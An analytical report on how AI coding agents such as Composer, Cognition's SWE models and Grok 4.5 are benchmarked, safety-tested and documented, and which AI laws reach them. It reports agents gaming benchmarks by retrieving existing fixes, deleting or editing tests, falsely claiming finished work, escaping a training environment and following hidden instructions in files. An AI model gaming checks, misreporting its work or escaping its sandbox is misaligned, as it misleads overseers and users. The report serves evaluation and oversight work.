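Artificial Analysis later replaced the first of these with another benchmark, DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 38 on the revised index and Composer 2 scored 27. Composer 2.5 had lost ground to its rivals, however. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which had ranked below it in May, now scored 46 in the same Cursor harness, though it cost $2.01 a task against $0.08 for Composer 2.5.

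The index has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now lists FrontierCode-AA 2.0 as one of its components. This test appears from its name to be based on the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which gives agents short task descriptions and requires them to work out what a project's maintainers want. If so, an independent index now relies partly on a test designed by one of the companies it could rank, although Artificial Analysis runs the test.

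### How a model feels to use

Cognition's preview of SWE-1.6 beat SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, even though the preview model overthought, looped and checked its own work excessively. Baronio and colleagues say that benchmarks like SWE-Bench Pro don't capture "Model UX" (user experience), their term for how a model feels to use. They include in it guessing what the user wants from incomplete information, following instructions over many turns, and letting the user see what the agent is doing.

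In Windsurf's Arena mode, developers compared models on real tasks without knowing which was which. SWE-1.5 did better than Cognition expected, which the company attributes largely to the model's speed. A single vote doesn't show whether a developer preferred a model for its speed or its good judgment, or which habit put them off the other model.

For the final SWE-1.6, Cognition instead counted specific behaviors. Choudhury and colleagues found that, compared with the preview, the final model looped less often, used the terminal less often where a built-in tool would do, and called tools one at a time less often. An agent that needs five files gets them much faster by requesting them all at once than by waiting for each in turn.

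These counts are useful because anyone with the logs can repeat them. But they measure friction, and some friction protects the user. Windsurf users disliked approving so many terminal commands, but each approval was a chance to stop a dangerous one. Moving the model to built-in tools probably reduced both the approvals and the danger, since a file-search tool can do less damage than a terminal. The effect of the penalty on long attempts is harder to judge. It reduced needless checking, and Cognition showed that the model still solved as many tasks. That result can't show whether the model still checks a folder's contents before deleting it.

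### Looking up the answers

Public coding benchmarks often use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent with a terminal may be able to find the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* used an AI agent to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro to see how often this happens. For each attempt, the auditor read the problem and everything the model did, without knowing whether the attempt had passed.

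It found that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix rather than working it out. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the corrected code on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's saved history for the later change that fixed the bug. On a similar benchmark, one agent tried to reproduce an old bug with the copy of the program installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the answer.

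Jain then ran the models in a stricter harness. It deleted the project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% |
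| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The stricter rules change the ranking as well as the scores. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting for SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one. Cursor also reported that Composer 2.5, its own model, had the largest drop in the study on SWE-bench Pro.

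A model that looks up an answer may still be able to solve the task alone. If 63% of Opus's successes were lookups, they account for about 55 of every 100 tasks. With lookups blocked, Opus solved only 14 fewer tasks per 100, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those 55 anyway. This estimate is rough because the strict harness also blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, and may not have blocked every lookup. Jain also doesn't report checking the auditor's verdicts against human ones.

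If a coding agent's test score depends on finding an existing fix, the score overstates how useful the agent will be, even though a good programmer would search for one too. As the US standards institute NIST explains, an agent fixing real software can't copy a solution that hasn't been written yet. For example, nobody has fixed the developer's invoice bug, so the agent would have no fix to find.

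Others have also found models cheating on benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower under anti-cheating controls. Poolside, which trains its own coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that it removed the saved history from its tests and then found further layers of cheating. It couldn't stop the deepest layer by repairing the benchmark alone.

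These results cast doubt on some published gains. Composer's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose by 6.1 points between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, less than the 7.5 points that Composer 2.5 lost in the strict harness. Without a strict score for Composer 2, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better coding. The same doubt applies to the rise from 12% to 47% in Artificial Analysis' May results if its version of SWE-Bench Pro left the same routes open. Cognition's researchers read hundreds of SWE-Bench Pro attempts and fixed faults such as missing software and memory failures, but their examples don't include lookups.

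Jain argues that the problem is a reason to use tests built from private code, such as CursorBench. Agents can't find the solutions to those tests on the public web, but they may still find them in the project's own history. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own merged code. Agents recovered solutions from the saved history and earlier change requests. CursorBench also uses code that engineers have already committed, and Jain doesn't say whether its test environments hide the later history.

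Artificial Analysis now gives a score of zero to attempts that pass by breaking its rules, and it publishes how often this happens on FrontierCode-AA. Publishing both the corrected score and the rate of cheating is more informative than publishing the score alone, because a customer may care about the cheating itself.

### Testing an agent that has a terminal

A perfect score on any of these benchmarks wouldn't show that an agent is safe to leave alone with a company's files. Testers can plant a trap in an ordinary task and see what the agent does. In the invoice project, the traps might be:

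| Danger | Trap | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | The disk fills up during a test, and the largest folder holds the only backups | The agent deletes the backups |
| Hidden instruction | A downloaded file tells AI tools to send the settings file to an outside address | The agent sends it |
| Insecure code | The developer asks for a page that opens an invoice by its number | One customer can open another's invoices |
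| Leaked secret | The agent needs a bank password to run a test | The password ends up in committed code |
| False report | The test server is down | The agent says that the tests passed |

A program can score most of these traps by checking whether the backups still exist or whether a dummy server received the settings. Each trap needs a harmless version too, or an agent that refuses every task would score best. The traps also have to look real, because an agent that can recognise a borrowed benchmark task might also recognise a fake password and behave better than it would in real use.

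The closest existing benchmark for false reports is *ImpossibleBench*, which changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might say that an invoice must show the correct date, while the test requires the day before. An agent that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass means the agent took a shortcut, such as deleting the test or writing code that satisfies it but breaks the instructions.

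*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead made cheating easy, for example by letting agents edit the test files. It tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as complete coding agents, and compared three ways of detecting cheating. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. That lends some support to Jain's method.

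Endor Labs, a security company, measures how often agents write code that works and how often that code is also secure. It found that agents are good at writing working code but much worse at making it secure. Cheating had also inflated some security scores, so the company re-evaluated them. Cursor running GPT-5.5 scored highest on security, but that result is for OpenAI's model in Cursor's harness and doesn't show how Composer would perform.

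Outsiders could run all of these tests on Composer. Cursor offers no public API for it, but Artificial Analysis tested it through Cursor's command-line tool. Outsiders would need to test the harness and the model separately, because a harness that requires confirmation before every deletion can hide the model's tendency to delete recklessly until a developer turns confirmation off. Of the tests that Cursor lists beside CursorBench, the closest to safety tests are those that check whether the agent edits code when it should only answer a question and whether it handles interruptions well. Cognition's escape test for SWE-2.1 checks whether an agent breaks out of its isolated environment.

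### How many clean runs are enough

Rare failures require an enormous number of tests. Suppose an agent deletes something important in a fraction p of its sessions. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs.

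A limit of one deletion per 100,000 agent sessions isn't unreasonably strict for a popular product. If users ran a million sessions a day, it would still allow ten deletions daily.

Cursor can produce a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, or up to about 1,750 a year, and strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. The regression check that Jackson and colleagues describe can catch a sudden loss of coding skill, but it would need a very large number of runs to catch a rare dangerous behavior.

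Computing power is less of an obstacle than it might seem. At the $0.07 and 9.3 minutes per task that Artificial Analysis measured for standard Composer 2.5, 300,000 runs would cost $21,000 and take 46,500 machine-hours. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of environments at once to train the first Composer, so it could finish them in about an hour. Repeating those runs for each of the five dangers on every checkpoint would cost about $184 million a year.

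Inventing enough different situations is harder than repeating them. Cursor could run 30 traps 10,000 times each, but if the outcome depends on the trap and not on chance, the repeats add almost no information. If the model passed all 30 traps, the upper bound on its failure rate would then be about 10%, not the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent runs would give.

Frequent updates also allow a model to get worse gradually without failing a test. Suppose each checkpoint resists hidden instructions 0.05 percentage points less often than the one before, and the test can detect only drops of two points or more. Each checkpoint would pass when Cursor compared it with its predecessor, but after 40 checkpoints, or about eight days, the model would resist hidden instructions two points less often. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

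### Releasing in stages, monitoring and larger tests

A company can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few users first, as Cognition did with the SWE-1.6 preview. This works well for common faults like overthinking, but much less well for rare ones. With a million sessions a day, giving a checkpoint to 1% of users for an hour would produce about 417 sessions. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.7%. Staged release also conflicts with real-time RL, which needs large amounts of data from the newest checkpoint. If only 1% of users have it, the data arrives a hundred times more slowly.

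Monitoring can continue after everyone has the new version. The harness carries out every command, so it can check the model's claim that "all tests passed" against the terminal output, or spot a password in code that the agent is about to commit. Cursor could then withdraw a bad checkpoint quickly. But withdrawing it would not restore a database that a user had already lost, and a subtle security hole may leave no trace in the session.

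Fixed limits in the harness are better protection against irreversible damage. Vaughan describes how Codex users can restrict which folders the agent may write to and what it may reach on the network. These limits apply to every checkpoint, so a company can test them thoroughly once, then again whenever the harness changes. They can't prevent all such damage, because an agent that deploys software needs access to the systems it could break.

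Cursor could also save its full set of tests for large changes, such as a new base model, and run lighter ones in between. But the size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. A quirk in the reward led Composer to ask questions instead of editing, and each update along the way may have looked harmless. Any change to the reward, the tools or the agent's permissions should therefore get the full set too. Running the full set every week as well would catch gradual decline. At the prices above, weekly tests for all five dangers would cost about $5.5 million a year, 3% of the cost of testing every checkpoint.

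## What the companies publish about safety

A developer who lets an agent run commands unattended has to rely largely on what the agent's maker has published about it. Frontier developers usually publish a system card or model card, which describes a model's training, abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The main public accounts of Composer and the SWE models are launch posts and research reports, which mostly explain how good the models are and how the companies trained them. Many developers depend on these models, and SWE-1.6 became the most used model in Windsurf, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places*.

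### The documents side by side

The table compares the longest document on Composer with the posts on the SWE models up to SWE-1.6 and with the card for Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. "Not mentioned" means only that the material in that column doesn't mention the test. The company may have run it privately or described it elsewhere.

| | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | SWE-1 (Cognition) | SWE-1.5 (Teo and colleagues) | SWE-1.6 (Baronio and colleagues; Choudhury and colleagues) | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) |
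|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 | Not mentioned | Open-source, unnamed | Same as SWE-1.5, unnamed | SpaceXAI's own |
| User data | Mostly code, sources unnamed | "Insight" from editor use | Handmade tasks that mirror product use | Early users' feedback | Anonymised Cursor data, in a footnote |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Tests cover coding and behaviour | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cyber, biology, chemistry |
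| Agent misbehaviour tests | Needless edits, interruptions, ambiguous requests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts of looping and terminal use | False claims of finished work |
| Outside testers | Cursor ran Composer's tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For coding and office work |
| Known failures | Reasoning left in comments, terminal overuse | Slightly behind the best models | More failed tool calls in other harnesses | Overthinking, loops, slow tool use | Biased framing, some harmful answers |
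| Policy for updates | Regression tests, described in a separate post | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Preview for some users first | Monitoring and patching of failed refusals |

Cursor's disclosures are spread across several posts. Its post on real-time RL describes the broken tool calls, and the Composer 2.5 launch post describes the shortcuts that model found in training. A model card would put these in one place, so customers wouldn't have to find and combine them.

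A company loses almost nothing by naming its base model, and doing so helps readers a lot because they can look up what others have found about that model. Cursor left Kimi out of Composer 2's launch post but has named it since. Cognition has also become more open. It has not named the base model of SWE-1.6, but Pan and colleagues name Kimi K2.7 as the base of SWE-1.7, and Cognition names Kimi K3 as the base of SWE-2. Readers can therefore connect SWE-2 with the American and British government tests in which K3 helped to develop exploits, and ask whether Cognition's training changed that behavior.

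### Where Cursor and Cognition disclose more

Cursor has published much more about its training methods than its frontier partner, SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's training in two sentences and a footnote, and doesn't give the model's size. Cursor gives Composer 2's size, the other base models it considered, the type of chips it used, the formula for the effort penalty, and several things that went wrong. For example, one compressed number format made RL training break down, so Cursor had to modify the format.

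This kind of detail would help another company build a similar model, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether Composer might delete a production database.

Cursor's reports of reward hacking are more directly useful for safety, because other developers can check their own models for the same tricks. The reports have already influenced the model card of SpaceXAI, a frontier developer, which ran SWE-Bench Pro with controls against cheating and cited Jain's audit as the source. This influence is less surprising because Cursor helped train Grok.

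Cognition has described a way to prevent reward hacking. In "reward hardening", as Teo and colleagues call it, human experts try to get a high score from the graders without doing the task properly. Several rounds exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed, though the post gives no figures. For SWE-2, Cognition used earlier checkpoints of the model to help harden the graders.

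The number of failures companies admit is a poor basis for ranking them on safety. Cursor's broken tool calls are on record because Cursor published them, and a company that found the same problem but didn't publish it would look safer.

Launch posts can also praise behaviour that a safety tester would want to examine as a risk. Cognition credits SWE-2 with "resourcefulness, within the user's boundaries". When a connection to an outside service was unavailable, the model reconstructed the data it needed from Slack messages it could already access. The user probably wanted this, but an agent with the same habit might get around a locked customer database by using an old password it found in a file. A safety document would report how often the model stops at a boundary, as well as how often it finds another route.

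### Cognition's tests of trustworthiness

The day after launching SWE-1.7, Cognition (2026) published a safety comparison between the model and its base, Kimi K2.7. The base model had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns. Cognition said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be trustworthy and that the model matched American models on these tests.

Cognition says the tests check whether a model repeats propaganda, complies with problematic requests, or writes less secure code depending on who it is working for. The last problem is easy to miss in ordinary use because a single result would not look suspicious. To detect it, a tester could ask for the same invoice page twice, once for a bank and once for a group that the Chinese government opposes, and count the security holes in each version.

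Cognition also argues that companies should run such tests in the harness where the model writes code. In one surveillance scenario, Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight attempts, while SWE-1.7 refused in all eight and raised civil-rights and privacy problems. This difference is very unlikely to be luck, because if the two models had been equally likely to refuse, the chance that all eight refusals came from SWE-1.7 would be 1 in 12,870. But eight attempts are too few to show that SWE-1.7 reliably refuses this request, since the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate is about 31%.

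The tasks behind the 87% figure were ones that other models refuse, so Kimi was bound to look worse than those models. Cognition also had a commercial reason to publicise a flaw that it said it had fixed. Even so, its comparison shows that an application-layer company can test the safety of its base model and its own model on the same tasks, and that further training can add refusals as well as remove them. A similar comparison would show what Cursor's training did to Kimi K2.5.

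### The Grok 4.5 card

In the card, dated 14 July, SpaceXAI says the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. That is a useful commitment, but customers had the model for six days before they could read the results.

| Test | What it measures | Result | Who designed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software vulnerabilities, with safeguards off | 80.4% | Outsiders |
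| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 65.5% | Outsiders |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry | 90.9% and 87.3% | Outsiders |
| Biology and chemistry refusals | Refusing dangerous requests, with safeguards on | 97.9% and 96.7% | SpaceXAI |
| General refusals | Complying with harmful requests | 1.1% | SpaceXAI |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with harmful requests that use tricks to get past refusals | 0.73% | SpaceXAI |
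| FalseClaimBench | Reporting honestly on finished work | 84.0% | SpaceXAI |
| MASK-Rectified | Lying under pressure | 0.67% | Outsiders, with SpaceXAI's changes to the grading |
| Sycophancy | Accuracy lost when a user insists on a wrong answer | 0.01% | SpaceXAI |

SpaceXAI tests what the model can do separately from what its safeguards allow, which makes the cyber results easier to understand. CyberGym measures ability, so SpaceXAI turned the safeguards off. For HackerBench, an internal test, it keeps them on and counts both the harmful requests the model carries out and the harmless ones it refuses. The comparison with Anthropic is less helpful because Claude Opus 4.8 refused every CyberGym task, so its 0.0% score doesn't measure its ability.

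The biology results are harder to interpret because SpaceXAI calls Grok's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold" without saying what the threshold is. When researchers introduced the virology test in 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, roughly a third of Grok's score. There may be good reasons to think a high score gives an attacker little practical help, but readers can't judge them without knowing the threshold. SpaceXAI's conclusion covers only people who already have training, so it doesn't address how much the model could help a novice.

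Despite the low jailbreak success rate, an attacker who tries repeatedly may succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.73% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 95 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since one trick may work every time while another never does. An attacker can reuse a trick that works, and an average over many tricks doesn't show whether such a trick exists.

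Grok also complied more often with the general set of harmful requests (1.1%) than with the jailbreaks (0.73%). The general set includes requests that hide their purpose, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty, and the lower rate doesn't mean that jailbreaks make the model safer.

FalseClaimBench is the most relevant test for someone who delegates coding work. It compares what the agent says it did with the final files. Grok scored 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65%, Opus 4.8 at 59% and GLM-5.2 at 38%. SpaceXAI designed the test and its own model came first, so outside replication would be valuable. If each task scores either 0 or 1, Grok still gave a false account in about one task in six, while its rate of lying on MASK-Rectified was under 1%. The two tests use different situations, but the gap suggests that a model that is honest in conversation can still be unreliable when reporting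 on its own work.

The card also leaves out dangers specific to coding agents. SpaceXAI put its jailbreaks in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In the invoice project, the attack would more likely be in a downloaded file that the agent reads. The card includes no test of that kind, and no test of whether the agent deletes files it should keep.

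It is also unclear how well the safeguards work inside Cursor. SpaceXAI describes them as refusal training, system prompts and filters that it may add when the model runs. It tested refusals on requests typical of consumer chat and says the results also apply to Grok Build, its command-line agent at the time. It doesn't say the same about Cursor, although Grok 4.5 was available there on every plan. The refusal training is part of the model and would work in any harness, but the system prompt and filters could differ.

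SpaceXAI names outside testers for some coding and office benchmarks but for none of the safety tests. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, customers learned of problems from both OpenAI and an outside tester. *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 disclosed that the model cheated on some tasks and fabricated research results. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, then evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and declined to vouch for its scores on long tasks.

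Cursor now links to a card for Grok 4.7 that includes safeguard evaluations, so such documents have continued to appear since SpaceX bought Cursor.

### The AI Agent Index

Researchers can also collect this information themselves. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, records the same details about each agent, including how its developer tested it for safety, what guardrails it has, how someone can monitor or stop it, and whether the developer restricts who may use it.

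The 2024 entry for Devin lists no safety evaluations and no restrictions on customers. It lists monitoring and shutdown as "Unknown". It includes two controls from Cognition: Devin offers to wait for confirmation on complex tasks and keeps a work log that users can read. The only benchmark result in the entry is 13.86% on SWE-Bench.

An index like this depends on what companies make public, so "None" doesn't prove that Cognition never tested Devin. The entry is also out of date, because Cognition has since published its trustworthiness results and, for SWE-2.1, cyber scores and an account of the model's escapes from its training environment. But the index has an advantage over company documents, because it has a space for awkward subjects that a company can leave out of its own launch post.

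### Who should document what

When one company trains the base model and another turns it into an agent, neither can describe the whole product. In the case of Composer 2, the knowledge is divided roughly like this:

| Question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the base model learn from, and how did it learn to refuse? | Moonshot, as the base developer |
| Did further training change its abilities or refusals? | Cursor, as the last company to train it |
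| Can the agent delete files without approval? | Cursor, as the maker of the harness |
| Does anyone check requests for abuse? | Cursor and its host, Fireworks |

The base developer's safety tests don't describe the models that other companies train from its work, although sharing one set of results would save a lot of effort. If Moonshot had accurately reported how often Kimi K2.7 complied with surveillance requests, the report would have been badly wrong about SWE-1.7. Further training improved the model in that case, but it can also weaken refusals. Moonshot can't test for this because it has no control over what others do with the weights once it publishes them.

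Making the application company responsible for everything doesn't work either. Cursor can measure how Composer behaves, but it can't reconstruct Kimi's training data from the parameters, so it may not know whether that data included benchmark answers or text planted to trigger harmful behaviour later.

A better rule would require each company to document its own work, and the company that last changed the parameters to test the model that customers receive. That company should repeat the base developer's safety tests where it can and publish both sets of scores. If the base developer published no tests, the company can run its own on both models, as Cognition did. When a customer chooses Claude in Cursor, Anthropic would still be responsible for testing the model, and Cursor only for testing what its harness lets the model do.

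Companies that work on a model together need to make clearer which of them is responsible for answering questions about it. A customer who wants to know how Cursor's data affected Grok 4.5's behaviour can't tell whether to ask Cursor or SpaceXAI.

### Whether a coding model needs a system card

One could argue that a model built only for programming doesn't need a system card. For example, testing Composer's knowledge of virology may seem pointless.

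Cursor could reasonably leave out some tests. Anyone who wants Kimi's knowledge of biology can download Kimi, and Cursor's training on code probably added little to it. A short check that Composer is no more capable or compliant in biology than Kimi, its base model, would be enough.

The argument fails for the abilities that Cursor's training improved, such as working in a terminal. An attacker could use those abilities too, and wouldn't get the improvement by downloading Kimi. A coding model can also do harm by writing exactly the program somebody requested, as Cognition's surveillance scenario shows.

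A model trained to write and run code can also do a good deal of biology. Grok 4.5 scored 93.8% on BixBench, a test of computational biology in which the model can use analysis tools. SpaceXAI stresses that the test contains nothing about weapons.

The card for a specialised model could therefore leave out most of the tests that a consumer chatbot needs. It should cover cyberattacks, harmful programs, hidden instructions, destructive commands and false reports, because these are the dangers that come with coding skill and access to a terminal.

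### What a card would cost

Smaller companies may not be able to afford the safety teams that frontier developers have, but they can afford to run the tests. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks. At the $0.44 per task that Composer 2.5's fast mode cost on Artificial Analysis' coding tests, one full run would cost about $660, and at Claude Code's $4.14 it would cost about $6,200. Security tasks may take longer than ordinary coding tasks, but even ten times the higher figure would be small compared with the cost of training.

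Experts cost more. Hiring four specialists for three months to design new tests and examine the results would cost $360,000, at an assumed $30,000 a month each. That is about 0.02% of the $2 billion in annualised revenue that Cursor reportedly had in March 2026, but 12% of revenue for a startup with $3 million. The objection is reasonable for the startup but not for Cursor, or for Cognition, which spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing.

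A startup could publish a shorter document that names the base model, explains the further training, gives the results of a few public tests and lists known failures. Cognition says it is contributing its research on trustworthiness to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced in July 2026. If the alliance publishes shared tests, a small company could run those instead of inventing its own, which would reduce the work further.

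Frequent updates are a harder problem, because no company could write a card for each of the 1,750 checkpoints Cursor could release in a year. Cursor could instead publish a full card for each named model and keep a dated log of later changes. In an entry, Cursor might report that it had changed the reward for asking questions, which tests it had repeated, and whether any score got worse. Cursor already runs regression tests before it deploys a checkpoint, so it should already have much of the information for this log.

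## Which AI laws reach these models

Several laws require AI developers to publish safety documents, but most apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 probably fall below the threshold in the three US states with such laws but above the European Union's. Cursor could therefore have to give the EU a risk assessment for a model that the state laws don't cover, even though the company's revenue is in the billions.

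### The tests in each law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

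New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has almost identical definitions. So does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act has lower thresholds and no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply those thresholds. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

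| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^23 for a general-purpose model; over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue test | $500 million for the extra duties | Same | Same | None |
| Modifying another firm's model | Later training counts along with the original run, but it's unclear whose compute matters | Same | Nearly the same | The modifier takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
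| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | A duty for systemic-risk models |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little beyond the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, and Illinois will require an annual independent audit.

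The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is usually the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If the model presents systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

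### An estimate of Composer's training compute

Cursor hasn't given Composer's total in FLOP, but Kimi K2.5's size and Cursor's claims about its own share allow a rough estimate. At six operations per active parameter per token, with Kimi's 32 billion active parameters and an assumed 30 trillion training tokens, the base model took about:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The token count is the less certain of the two inputs. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Build Fast with AI describes a chart that attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to the work that turned it into K2.5, and 85% to Cursor. If the two Kimi stages used equal compute, they probably used similar numbers of tokens, for a total of about 31 trillion.

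The chart puts Kimi's share of Composer 2.5 at 15%, and handyai also reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute. For Composer 2, Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base's share at about a quarter. Dividing Kimi's compute by these shares gives the estimated totals:

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5's training | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi's claimed share of the total | 25% | 15% |
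| Estimated total | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's part of the total | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total compared with the EU's 10^25 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
| Total compared with the states' 10^26 | 23% | 38% |

These conclusions would hold even if the token count were far off. With Robinson's share, Composer 2 would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold only if Kimi K2.5 had trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens, which is less than Moonshot used for K2 alone. Composer 2.5 would pass the states' threshold only if Kimi K2.5 had trained on more than 78 trillion tokens.

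The amount of computing is also plausible. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half that in practice. At that rate, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would have taken 10,000 of these chips about 40 days, and Cursor used newer, faster chips.

The claimed shares are harder to check. Robinson may have measured chip-hours or cost instead of operations, and a new chip can perform several times as many operations per hour as an old one. The estimate also leaves out any compute Moonshot used for Kimi's reinforcement learning, which would raise every total.

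The compute estimate also depends on the formula. The Commission publishes a version based on total parameters, but only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Applying it to Kimi's 1.04 trillion total parameters would give 1.9 × 10^26 operations for Kimi alone, which is above the states' threshold. That would greatly overstate Kimi's compute, because Kimi uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token.

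### Which operations count

For reinforcement learning, the compute total depends on whether it includes generating the attempts. Training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the model forward and four to calculate the corrections. Generating a token takes only the two forward operations, so including it adds about a third to the compute used to train on the attempts.

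For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the training compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model passes 10^25 operations, it uses a broader measure that counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the company discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

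The guidelines don't mention RL attempts, but these attempts closely resemble the synthetic data in that example. If all of Cursor's work on Composer 2 had been RL and Robinson had left out the compute used to generate the attempts, adding it would raise the total from 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^25. The same correction would bring Composer 2.5 to about 4.9 × 10^25. The state laws don't specify whether generation counts, but both models would be below half of the states' threshold either way.

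Cursor's use of low-precision number formats wouldn't reduce the count, because the Commission treats all operations equally. Companies may leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, training reward models and training a model they distil from. If Kimi did learn from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the compute used to train Claude wouldn't count towards Kimi or Composer.

The Commission accepts an error margin of up to 30% of the reported estimate. For Composer 2, that gives a range of about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, entirely above the threshold.

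Cursor's live updates add little to Composer 2's training compute. If each five-hour cycle trained on 5 billion tokens, a year of cycles would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7% of the model's estimated total. A company still has to track this compute, because the Commission expects providers to monitor it for as long as the model is in use.

### Cursor as a modifier

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't automatically become its provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

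modification > original ÷ 3

A modification passes the threshold if the base accounts for less than 75% of the combined compute. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi, which is nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the reported shares put Cursor at 17 times the threshold. Neither result depends on how many tokens Kimi was trained on. Robinson's figure, given in defence of Composer 2, is the best public evidence that Cursor is a provider in the EU.

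This test appears to use the narrow measure when the base model is without systemic risk, which helps Cursor slightly. Even if all of Cursor's training was RL and a quarter of the compute was used to generate attempts, excluding that quarter would leave 2.25 times Kimi's compute.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test now, but it expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. Composer looks like an early example of a modification that meets the test.

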